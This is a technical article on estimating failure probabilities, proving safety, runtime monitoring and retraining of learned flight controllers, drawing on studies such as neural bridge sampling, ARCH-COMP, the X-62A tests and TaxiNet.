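Here d(x) is the closest the run came to failing, and is zero for a failure. β is a scaling constant, and θ is a setting between 0 and 1. For a run with βd = 0.5, the second factor is 0.90 when θ is 0.01, 0.49 when θ is 0.5, and 0.009 when θ is 0.9. Raising θ therefore moves the chain gradually from ordinary runs to failures only. Over the same range, the total probability under the formula shrinks from 1 to p_fail. The average of d at each setting gives the rate of shrinkage, and adding up the rates gives the answer as a logarithm:

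ln p_fail = −∫₀¹ β × (average d at θ) / [θ (ln θ)²] dθ

Lipkis and Agogino tested this on a drone whose altitude control had failed. A run counted as a failure if random disturbances made the drone drop more than 15 metres in five steps. The true probability of failure is 9.85 × 10⁻¹², and about 10 million runs gave an estimate of 8.6 × 10⁻¹². The natural logarithms of these values are −25.34 and −25.48. The standard error of the logarithm was 0.575, a factor of about 1.8 in either direction for the probability. Because the error is calculated on the logarithm, the range for the probability can't include zero. In 1,000 repeats, the estimates averaged about 0.7 standard errors too high, which errs on the side of caution.

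These accuracy tests are weak evidence about flight controllers, because neither aircraft had a working controller and the path to failure was obvious. The 2025 study also includes a hovering drone whose active control law contains a sign error. The law was supposed to ignore small position errors near the centre, but it ignored any error that was nearly equal along both axes, so the drone could drift away along a diagonal. Ten million plain runs produced no failures, but the chain produced many along the diagonals. An engineer could diagnose the bug from them, but the study gives no failure probability for this drone.

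Bridge sampling has better evidence from active controllers. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, much as multi-stage sampling does, but it replaces the hard threshold at each stage with a penalty that grows as the stages proceed, so runs far from failure gradually become less common. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) improves the method by using the simulator's gradients to steer runs toward failure. It also trains a neural network to reshape neighbouring stages so that they overlap more, which reduces the error in each ratio.

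One test was a rocket landing under a conventional control law, with the wind gusts described by 100 numbers. A landing failed if the rocket came down more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. The other controllers in the table are neural networks, one of which drives a car out of a valley and two of which race a car using camera images. Each method could use the same number of simulations per test, roughly 50,000 to 100,000. The errors are root-mean-square values over ten trials, and those for the racing cars include only the random scatter.

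| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multi-stage sampling | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Car in a valley | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing car, policy 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing car, policy 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

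Average score was a poor guide to rare failures for the two racing policies. Their averages were almost the same, 903 and 899, but one policy had a catastrophic run more than twice as often as the other.

Multi-stage sampling did worse than plain sampling on the car in the valley, where the failures lie in a thin, irregular region that is easy to miss. Bridge sampling did better but still had an error of 31 percent. On a simple synthetic problem, plain sampling was better for failures more common than about one in 1,000. The method also relies on gradients, which become unstable when an aircraft touches the runway. For the racing cars, whose simulator supplied no gradients, Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model and used its gradients. A bounced landing would probably need a similar model.

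### Moving a box of states through the loop

Even a good estimate always leaves some probability of failure. A proof can rule out failure for every starting state in a set and every disturbance within stated limits. Reachability analysis does this by propagating the whole set of states through the closed-loop system at once.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes a common version that uses boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. At each control step, the computer finds the commands that the controller could give from any state in the box, then calculates a new box that is certain to contain every possible next state. It also encloses the states that the aircraft passes through between steps. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe up to that time. If the new set of boxes also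 lies inside the previous one, the controller is safe indefinitely, because the aircraft can never leave the states already checked.

Take a drone that is 9 to 11 metres above its target height, with a vertical speed v between −1 and 1 metre per second. Its network has a single hidden unit and commands this acceleration, where h is the height above the target:

a = −0.2 × max(0, h + 2v)

With a time step of half a second and the simplest update rule, one step of box arithmetic gives:

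- h + 2v: from 9 − 2 = 7 to 11 + 2 = 13
- a: from −2.6 to −1.4
- new height, h + 0.5v: from 8.5 to 11.5
- new speed, v + 0.5a: from −2.3 to 0.3

Box arithmetic widens the range of speeds from 2 to 2.6 metres per second, but the true range shrinks to 1.8. The controller gives a climbing drone a stronger downward command than a sinking one at the same height. Box arithmetic ignores this connection and combines the highest speed with the weakest command, which never happens. Substituting the formula for a gives a new speed of 0.8v − 0.1h, which runs from −1.9 to −0.1. After three steps, box arithmetic gives a range of 4.5 metres per second, while the true range is 1.2.

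Even a box with exact ranges contains impossible states. To finish the step at 11.5 metres, the drone must start at 11 metres and climb at 1 metre per second, which leaves it with a speed of −0.3 metres per second. It cannot finish at that height with a speed of −0.1, but the box contains that corner, so the calculation for the next step has to include it.

The network adds its own error when the input to a hidden unit can be positive or negative, so that the unit is on for some states in the box and off for others. Many tools enclose the unit's bent function between two straight lines and treat every value between the lines as possible.

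If the box grows enough, it causes a false alarm by touching an unsafe state that the real drone never reaches. Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller without a certificate isn't necessarily unsafe, and one of their car controllers passed 1,000 simulated runs but failed the safety proof. Better software can reduce false alarms but not eliminate them, because no algorithm can always compute the exact set of reachable states for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with mode switches.

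Tools limit the growth by using shapes that preserve the connections between variables, such as polynomials in the starting state. They can also split the starting box into smaller ones and analyse each separately. Splitting quickly increases the computation needed, since halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 boxes.

### Collision-avoidance networks

A proof about a network on its own avoids the repeated growth. The best-known aircraft example is ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones, in which 45 small neural networks replace a very large table of advice. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the drone's own speed. One property to prove is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof must cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges.

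ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the yearly competition for tools that analyse networks in isolation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, entered every benchmark. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The penalty reflects a real concern, because a bug in a tool can make its proofs wrong.

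Rounding can also affect a proof, because many tools produce proofs for exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other disproved it. In 2026 the inputs of a counterexample had to meet the limits exactly. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the aircraft needs.

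Whether two aircraft stay apart depends not only on correct advice but also on how the pilot responds and what advice comes next, so a proof of safety has to cover the closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate yearly competition for closed-loop proofs. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, which divide into 23 problems. CROWN-Reach proved or disproved 21 of them. CORA settled 20 as specified and one more with a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach settled 15, and immrax reported answers to 6 under a different assumption about how often the controller acts.

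| Flight task | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one couldn't decide |
| Simplified aeroplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Rotating body avoids an unsafe state | 6 | 3 s | Three tools proved it, and the report gives conflicting results for a fourth |
| VerticalCAS keeps aircraft apart vertically | 4 | 10 s | 3 of 8 cases proved, 5 violated |
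| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | Two tools couldn't decide |

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu that gives only climb and descent instructions. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous instruction. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the tools test four descent rates toward it. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools check only two cases, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle value and one in which the pilot always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closer. The three proofs therefore don't cover a pilot who varies the response.

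The violations also need careful interpretation. At the fastest descent, 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb command allowed from the first second would leave at most 97 feet of vertical separation after two seconds, and the requirement is 100. Every state in that starting box is in the losing set, so no network could pass. The requirement also ignores horizontal distance. During those ten seconds the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation here isn't yet a near mid-air collision.

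The strongest positive result is for the quadrotor. It starts with positions within 0.4 metres of zero and speeds within 0.4 metres per second, but it starts perfectly level and meets no wind. CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the box of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the box was made 100 times narrower in each of six variables, which leaves a trillionth of its volume.

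The aeroplane model is simple, despite having 12 variables. Mass and gravity are both set to 1, and the network commands forces and moments directly, so the model includes no separate lift, drag or stall. The starting range includes attitude angles already at the limit. From the most extreme corner of that range, the aeroplane drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds.

The docking benchmark shows that safety can be hard to prove over a long run even with only four variables. Random simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes" over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The narrow starting margin probably contributes too, since the fastest permitted start is less than 2 percent below the limit at the closest distance. JuliaReach completed the proof in about 7 seconds with the range of starting speeds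 halved.

Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. In 2024, *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, reported that verification results were still improving from year to year. In 2026, the tools proved and disproved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach solved several of them two to four times as fast.

### Gust models and aircraft models

Estimates are very sensitive to the disturbance model. In the example with the 4.75 gust, if real gusts are 10 percent stronger than modeled, the failure probability rises from one in a million to nearly eight in a million. The estimate from 540 runs had a standard error of 10 percent, but that figure measures the randomness of the draws and doesn't include any error in the gust model.

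A proof of safety requires a limit on how strong gusts can be, but not the probability of each gust. An engineer can combine such a proof with a probability model of the gusts. If a proof covers every sequence of three gusts between −4.5 and 4.5, the chance of a failure is at most the chance that at least one gust falls outside those limits, which is about 2 in 100,000. For a proof that covers 100 gusts, this upper bound is about 7 in 10,000. To support a claim of one in a million, the proof would have to cover even stronger gusts, and wider limits make the boxes grow faster.

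Both methods depend on the model of the aircraft, but a proof can depend on details of it that seem minor. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the same controller as acting continuously and found a violation. A proof about an aircraft would need the right control period, sensor delays and actuator lags, since small timing differences can matter, as they did at Tallinn.

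A proof also doesn't cover runs that begin outside its set of starting states. The car in the valley from the bridge-sampling tests had a formally verified controller. The proof was valid, but it covered only a range of starting positions with the car at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, it missed the verified performance level about 16 times in a million runs.

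A false alarm can lead an engineer to repair the controller's behavior in a state that the aircraft never reaches, and the repair can cause a regression elsewhere. Replaying the suspected state from a normal start can help, since a concrete failing run confirms that the failure is real. When an estimate misses a type of failure, engineers have no suspected state to replay.

### What applies to a full flight controller

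Sampling can already estimate the failure probability of a full flight controller if a simulator can run it with the aircraft, landing gear and spoiler logic. The estimate has to be stated with its conditions, for example "below one in a million per landing for this version of the policy and this gust model". The rocket tests suggest that probabilities around one in 100,000 can be measured to within about 10 percent, even with 100 gust variables. Published estimates near one in a trillion come from aircraft that only drift, so a similar figure for a learned landing policy would need much stronger support.

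No proof in either competition covers a full flight controller. The quadrotor proof comes closest, but it includes no wind, ground contact or mode logic. The time horizon may be a smaller obstacle for a bounce, which lasts only a few seconds. Network size may not be decisive either, because the docking controller's hidden layers are the same size as those in Ren and colleagues' drone policy, and JuliaReach could analyse that controller from a smaller box of starting states. The main difficulty is contact with the runway, which involves abrupt forces and mode switches.

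An engineer can still prove useful limits on the network alone, for example, that the policy never commands more than a small nose-down elevator movement below 50 feet, for any combination of speed, pitch and descent rate in the approved range. At Luton, a series of nose-down inputs from 32 feet led to the hard landing. The engineer still has to rely on sampling to assess whether the aircraft would land within 2.6 g, because that also depends on the gusts and the landing gear.

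## Flight tests under a runtime monitor

A flight test can show whether a failure that a search found in simulation also occurs in the real aircraft or is an artefact of the simulator. It may also expose a failure that the simulator could not produce because its model left out the cause. Some engineers give this as the reason nobody predicted the Hornet's falling leaf. Provoking a failure in flight is dangerous, so a runtime monitor checks the aircraft against set limits and hands control to a fallback when the aircraft approaches one.

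### How often simulated failures recur

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) gives the best figures for small drones. It presents SaFUZZ, a tool that looks for faults in how a drone's software handles changes of flight mode. The team tried to reproduce six simulated faults on real drones and succeeded with four. The other two came from differences between the simulator and the real drone in geofence behaviour (how it treats a virtual boundary) and failsafe behaviour (its automatic response to a problem).

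The sample of six faults is so small that, even if it were random, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. The faults were also in autonomy software with explicit modes, so they are weak evidence about learned policies.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) also ran track tests of cases that had passed in simulation. They built a detailed digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were unsafe on the track, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were safe on the track.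 These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe and 15 safe cases.

In both studies, roughly a third of the simulated failures did not recur, so an engineer who repaired every simulated failure without checking it might waste much effort on artefacts. The 6.7 percent of passing cases that turned out unsafe are more worrying, because nobody would normally look at them again. That rate doesn't apply to passing runs in general, because Fremont and colleagues picked cases to represent different kinds of behaviour instead of drawing them at random.

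*HIFuzz* (2023), a study of drone tests that involve human operators, reports a fault that for several months affected about one in seven real take-offs by the team's own drones but never appeared in the simulator. The study warns that race conditions in particular may appear only in real flight. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, and a simulator may not reproduce the timing.

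If a fault occurs in one take-off in seven, an unrepaired controller would make 20 clean take-offs in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so a team could check a repair in a day. The same check for a fault that occurs in one take-off in 1,000 would need about 3,000 take-offs.

### How a runtime monitor works

Engineers often call the general pattern Simplex, or run-time assurance. It combines a main controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler fallback that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of the two moves the control surfaces. The monitor repeats the same steps in every control cycle, perhaps 20 times a second:

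1. It reads the aircraft's state, such as height, descent rate and load factor.
2. It compares the state with its limits.
3. If the state is inside every limit, it passes on the policy's command.
4. If the state reaches a limit, it disconnects the policy and passes on the fallback's command.
5. The fallback stabilises the aircraft and keeps control until a pilot takes over or a set of checks allows the policy to resume.

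A control law that levels the wings and climbs may be enough for the fallback, which doesn't have to perform the mission well. Engineers can then focus verification on the monitor and the fallback, and change the policy between flights without repeating that work.

The hard part is deciding where to put the limits. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 feet per second. Its fallback takes one second to respond and then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 2 g, or 64.4 feet per second squared. Before it levels off, the aircraft loses:

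200 × 1 + 200² / (2 × 64.4) = 511 feet

If the aircraft's best pull-up is 4 g with no delay, it needs only 155 feet to recover, so the losing set at this descent rate begins at 155 feet. Between 155 and 511 feet, some sequence of commands could still save the aircraft, but this fallback could not. A monitor that switched to the fallback at 200 feet would act before the aircraft entered the losing set, but the aircraft would still hit the ground.

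The limit also needs a margin. With 20 checks a second, the aircraft can fall another 10 feet between checks. If the altimeter can be wrong by 50 feet, the limit rises to 571 feet.

A general rule covers any kind of limit. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can recover the aircraft. In state s, the monitor may leave the policy in control for one more cycle only if:

f(s, a, x) is in R for every command a and every disturbance x

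Here f gives the next state, and the disturbances stay within stated limits. The rule does not depend on the policy, so it applies to every command. Checking it requires reachability analysis over only one control cycle, so the boxes have little time to grow. Computing R is harder, and the result depends on a model of the aircraft and the fallback.

Errors in that model could defeat the monitor. SaFUZZ's two mismatches involved geofence and failsafe functions, which serve as a drone's limit and fallback, the kind of software a monitor depends on. A team that had tested those functions only in simulation would have misunderstood how they worked.

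### Needless takeovers and risky handovers

A cautious limit interrupts many flights that were never in danger. In a dive at 100 feet per second, the same calculation gives a limit of 233 feet, including margins, so a fixed floor of 571 feet would cause needless takeovers. The limit therefore has to vary with the aircraft's state. Even then, the monitor would interrupt every landing, because the calculation gives a limit of 61 feet at 10 feet per second, a typical descent rate on the approach to a runway. Close to the runway, the monitor would need a more accurate altimeter and a different kind of limit, such as a maximum descent rate for each height.

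A bounce leaves even less time to recover. A fallback that takes a second to respond would probably have been too slow for the 12-foot bounce at Ponta Delgada. To prevent that hard landing, a monitor would have had to block the thrust-lever movement that released the spoilers.

A needless takeover can also be dangerous, because the handover is itself a transition state. The fallback starts with the aircraft in an unusual attitude, and its stored values may be out of date. For example, many control laws add up past errors to correct a steady drift. If the fallback keeps adding while it is disconnected, it can build up a large correction and apply it all at once when it takes over. The Tallinn accident followed a handover from failed main computers to backups that could give conflicting indications of whether the aircraft was flying.

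A takeover by the monitor improves safety only if it is less likely to fail than the policy would have been from the same state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 flights that reach a monitor's limit would have crashed without a takeover. Then 999 of every 1,000 takeovers are needless. If the handover itself causes a crash one time in 1,000, the monitor causes as many crashes as it prevents.

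If the monitor returns control to the policy as soon as the aircraft is back inside the limit, the policy and the backup controller may alternate rapidly. Designers can avoid this by requiring the aircraft to hold a wider margin for a set time before the policy resumes control.

A takeover also ends the experiment, so an engineer looking for rare failures doesn't learn whether the policy would have recovered. However, the logged state is a good starting point for simulation, where the policy can continue without the monitor.

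### The X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses a monitor of this kind on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to test different flight controllers. According to The Air Current, the monitor checks more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s. In 2022 the school upgraded the aircraft's computers to run machine-learning models but left the safety trips unchanged.

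Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in these tests. He told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to get worse before they improve. This delay is why the system switches early. Gray, who was speaking about his own school's programme, also said that the trips protect the aircraft very well and that every test was no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

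The best-known tests were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kohler (2024) reports in an Air Force article, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

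The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging. However, Kohler doesn't report the number of automatic trips, so it is unclear how often the monitor took over or whether it needed to.

Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights, which shows how quickly a team can change experimental software when a separate monitor protects the aircraft. He doesn't describe the changes as repairs to a learned policy, and they may include interfaces, displays and ordinary control code. Line counts also don't usually include the changes that retraining makes to a network's weights.

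Several more campaigns followed, and most of the claims about their results come from Lockheed Martin, which supplied the AI. In February 2026 the company announced Have Remy, a test of automatic missile evasion. The Aviationist reports that Lockheed trained the system on billions of simulated missions and claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" in more than 100 test points. The company also said engineers could develop and test updates within hours. The Aviationist notes that the announcement doesn't make clear whether the team alternated between training and flight or went through the sequence once.

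Students at the school also gave feedback on software that measures how closely the system's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This comparison could warn engineers when their simulated results no longer apply, which a monitor of speed or load factor wouldn't do.

In April 2026, the X-62A flew a campaign called HAVE HEAT. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. It calls the system effective and reliable but doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The live data still matters because, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, aircraft like the X-62A typically fly against simulated sensor inputs, which are much cleaner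 than real ones.

The Air Force's own statements focus on testing methods. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes HAVE HOLIDAYS, a parallel campaign in which the school tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* attributes the same claim to the Air Force. Neither report gives results for the new rules.

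### An interceptor trained in a faulty simulator

At a university in the Netherlands, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, flew a learned policy on a 2.9-kilogram aeroplane designed to intercept other drones. The policy uses the aircraft's own motion and a filtered camera estimate of the target's position to command the throttle and control surfaces directly. As a fallback, a human pilot could cut off the policy and switch to the autopilot's stabilised mode.

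Early tests often failed, and the team could not tell whether the policy or the vision system was the cause. They therefore had a computer simulate camera detections of a virtual target, so that they could test the policy alone. The last tests used a real aircraft as the target.

| Target | Attempts | Counted as intercepted | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | One turned away about 70 metres out |
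| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | Two missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres, two aborted |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | One chased a bird or another aircraft, two unsuccessful |

In training, an interception meant passing within 3 metres of the target. With the real aircraft, both pilots took over to avoid a collision, so the team had to estimate the distances afterwards from video frames. They estimated 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres for the three successes, although the aircraft probably came closer after those frames. The flights show that the policy can pursue a real, manoeuvring target, but they are weaker evidence that it meets the 3-metre standard.

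One fault occurred because the policy received data too slowly. It had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in the early flights. At 25 metres per second, the aircraft travels about half a metre between updates at the training rate and up to 2.5 metres at the slowest flight rate. The team fixed this by changing the software around the policy and left the policy unchanged.

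Another problem appeared after an interception. Each training run ended when the aircraft reached its target, so the policy was never trained on what came next. In flight, the aircraft stayed under control, passed through the virtual target and turned aggressively to bring the target back into view.

A third fault appeared when the pilot connected and disconnected the policy in flight. An earlier version of the policy took the time since the start of the engagement as an input. The policy kept running even while disconnected, so the clock soon passed any value from training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input. Simulation had missed the fault because each simulated engagement began with the clock at zero.

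After the successful flights, the team discovered an error in the training simulator itself. The program had mixed up acceleration measured relative to the ground with acceleration measured relative to the turning aircraft. To turn at a rate ω while flying at speed V with its nose pointing along its path, an aircraft needs this sideways acceleration:

correct simulator: ωV

faulty simulator: 2ωV

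At 25 metres per second and a turn rate of 23° per second, the correct value is about 10 metres per second squared, or 1 g. The faulty simulator required 2 g, so the policy had learned to fly an aeroplane that was twice as hard to turn as the real one.

The team kept the policy anyway. They had stopped developing new policies after this one first intercepted virtual targets, because they wanted to fly a single policy in as many experiments as possible. A retrained policy would probably have performed better, but the earlier flights would not have provided evidence about it.

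Van Hamersveld and colleagues think the error shows how robust the policy is. Training varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30 percent, which may have helped, but the error also happened to make training harder than real flight. If the simulator had made turning too easy, the policy might have started its turns too late. Successful flights also don't prove a simulator correct, since these flights didn't reveal an error of a factor of two.

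### Recovery after falls and collisions

Two 2026 studies deliberately put small quadrotors into rare states. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong et al., 2026) trains a policy to take off after a fall, even when the drone is lying upside down. *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi et al., 2026) trains a policy to recover after a soft-framed drone flies into a wall.

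| Test | Learned recovery | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| From the ground, undisturbed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| From the ground, in wind | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| From the ground, with added weight | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| After hitting a wall at 3 m/s | 9 of 11 | 10 of 15 |
| After hitting a wall at 5 m/s | 19 of 22 | 1 of 14 |

In the ground tests, the comparison was also a learned policy, but a simpler conventional controller carried out its commands. In simulation, the two versions succeeded 95 and 89 percent of the time over 5,000 runs each. The larger gap with added weight suggests that the better low-level controller, which estimates unexpected turning forces and corrects for them, made up for some of the simulator's errors, but ten flights per test are too few to confirm this.

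That study counted a simulated run as a success if it ended within 0.5 metres horizontally of the target, but a real flight only had to recover without a crash. In undisturbed flights, the real drone's maximum drift averaged 0.53 metres, compared with 0.35 in simulation, so some of the real successes might have failed the simulator's test. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the extra drift to the optical-flow sensor, which measures motion from a downward-facing camera.

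The wall tests used the drone's stock autopilot for comparison. It failed because its state estimator rejects any velocity measurement that differs too much from its own prediction, a rule that normally protects it from bad data. When the drone hit the wall at 5 metres per second, its velocity reversed within tens of milliseconds. The estimator then rejected correct measurements for at least a second, so the autopilot flew as if the drone were nearly stationary while it was moving backwards at more than 4 metres per second.

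The REFLEX policy ignores the velocity estimate and stabilises the drone using its motion sensors and the direction of gravity. Hermeler and colleagues recorded 47 real collisions instead of simulating them, and started 70 percent of the training runs from the states that followed, so those starting states were certain to be reachable. A landing policy could train in a similar way from states recorded just after touchdown, without an accurate model of the first contact, though it would still need an accurate model of the second contact.

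The conventional autopilot normally flies the drone and the learned policy is the fallback, which reverses the usual roles. After 0.3 seconds, the software resets the velocity, height and position estimates. It returns control to the autopilot once the drone's tilt is below 20°, its roll and pitch rates are low, and its velocity estimate roughly agrees with new measurements. These conditions must all hold at the same time for 0.1 seconds.

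All three failures at 5 metres per second came after the software had returned control:

- The estimator had already begun to reject measurements again, and its velocity soon pointed the wrong way. The pilot intervened.
- The autopilot switched to another copy of the estimator, which also had the direction wrong, and the drone flew back toward the wall.
- The estimator indicated a slight descent while the drone was climbing at 2.5 metres per second, and the checks missed the error.

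These cases are direct evidence that a handover can be the most dangerous part of a recovery. Hermeler and colleagues recommend adding a check of vertical motion and continuing to check the estimator after control returns to the autopilot.

At 5 metres per second the takeover was clearly worth the risk, since the stock autopilot failed in 13 of 14 flights. Ten of its flights ended in a safety net 7.5 metres from the wall, so a larger hall might have allowed a few more recoveries, but not enough to explain the difference. At 3 metres per second, chance could easily explain the difference between 9 of 11 and 10 of 15. A monitor that triggered REFLEX after every light bump might therefore add risk without much benefit.

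The comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning, because REFLEX also resets the estimator and the stock autopilot doesn't. A conventional recovery controller with the same reset might do as well, but Hermeler and colleagues haven't tested one.

The failure rate is also uncertain, since three failures in 22 trials are consistent with a true rate from 3 to 35 percent. The last 15 trials took place in a single flight and all succeeded, so all three failures were among the first seven trials. That would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, which suggests that trials within a flight share conditions and provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

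The experiments also did not test collision detection. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and triggered REFLEX as it reached the wall. Outside the laboratory, a monitor would have to recognise the impact from onboard sensors within a fraction of a second, and the figure of 19 in 22 doesn't account for missed impacts or false alarms.

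## Repair by retraining on the failures found

The most direct way to repair a learned policy is to retrain it with the failures in its training data, then check what else has changed. The check is needed because the policy computes every command from the same set of weights, so a change that corrects a bounce on landing can also alter a normal landing. With a gain table, an engineer can change the entries for one range of speeds and angles of attack, and the aircraft flies as before outside that range.

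### How a correction spreads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy computes the elevator command u, in degrees, from two weights and two features of the state:

u = w · f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s)

In a bounce that ends in a failure, the features are (1, 2) and the elevator needs 5 more degrees. In a normal landing they are (2, 1) and the command is already right. The smallest weight change that adds 5 degrees in the bounce points in the same direction as the bounce's own features:

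Δw = 5 × (1, 2) / (1² + 2²) = (1, 2)

- added in the bounce: 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 degrees
- added in the normal landing: 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 degrees

The bounce now has the right command, but every normal landing gets four-fifths of a correction it didn't need. The engineer can insist that the normal landing stay the same. With two weights, only one change then meets both conditions:

Δw = (−5/3, 10/3)

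This repair adds 5 degrees in the bounce and none in the normal landing. But protecting the normal landing increased the side effect at a third state, with features (0, 1), from 2 degrees under the first repair to 3.3. An engineer who tested only the bounce and the normal landing would not see this side effect.

A real network has many more weights, so training can satisfy many more conditions at once, but the aircraft can also enter infinitely many states. For small changes the arithmetic is the same, with f(s) replaced by the gradient, a list of how much the command changes when each weight changes slightly. A repair that changes the command in one state also changes it in states with similar gradients. The first repair would not have changed the command in a state with features (2, −1). A repair therefore does the least damage when the network represents the bounce very differently from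 ordinary flight.

### Finding out why TaxiNet failed

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for failures in TaxiNet, diagnosed them and repaired the system. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Its neural network only estimates position and heading, and a handwritten controller steers, as in the taxi controller that Julian and colleagues tested. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about learned policies that command the control surfaces directly.

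Boeing didn't tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess the gaps in advance. In most tests the simulated aircraft started up to 8 metres to one side of the centreline. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. The search varied the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The researchers chose starts from which the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time, so none was in the losing set.

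TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. Failures this common are easy to find, so the study is a better test of diagnosis and repair than of search.

The researchers plotted each run's robustness value against each setting. TaxiNet failed consistently in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along its length, where the airport map showed a second runway crossing the first and the painted markings were hard to see.

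TaxiNet's poor results at 2 to 3 p.m. under a clear sky were harder to explain, because the images were bright and it did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter, and at 2 p.m. TaxiNet did better under dark cloud. The researchers then ran the same clear-sky tests with and without simulated shadows. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. Since only the shadows had changed, this is strong evidence that they were a cause.

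A wrong position estimate and a bad steering controller can cause the same swerve. To find out which was responsible, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and reran the failures. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they retrained the network and left the steering controller unchanged. A different steering controller might still have tolerated larger errors in the estimates.

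### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers first built new training sets of the same size as Boeing's and kept the same training settings. They later tried adding images to an existing set and training the network further.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% |
| New set, conditions spread evenly | 83% |
| New set, more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% |
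| 82% network, trained further with 20% more random images | 85% |
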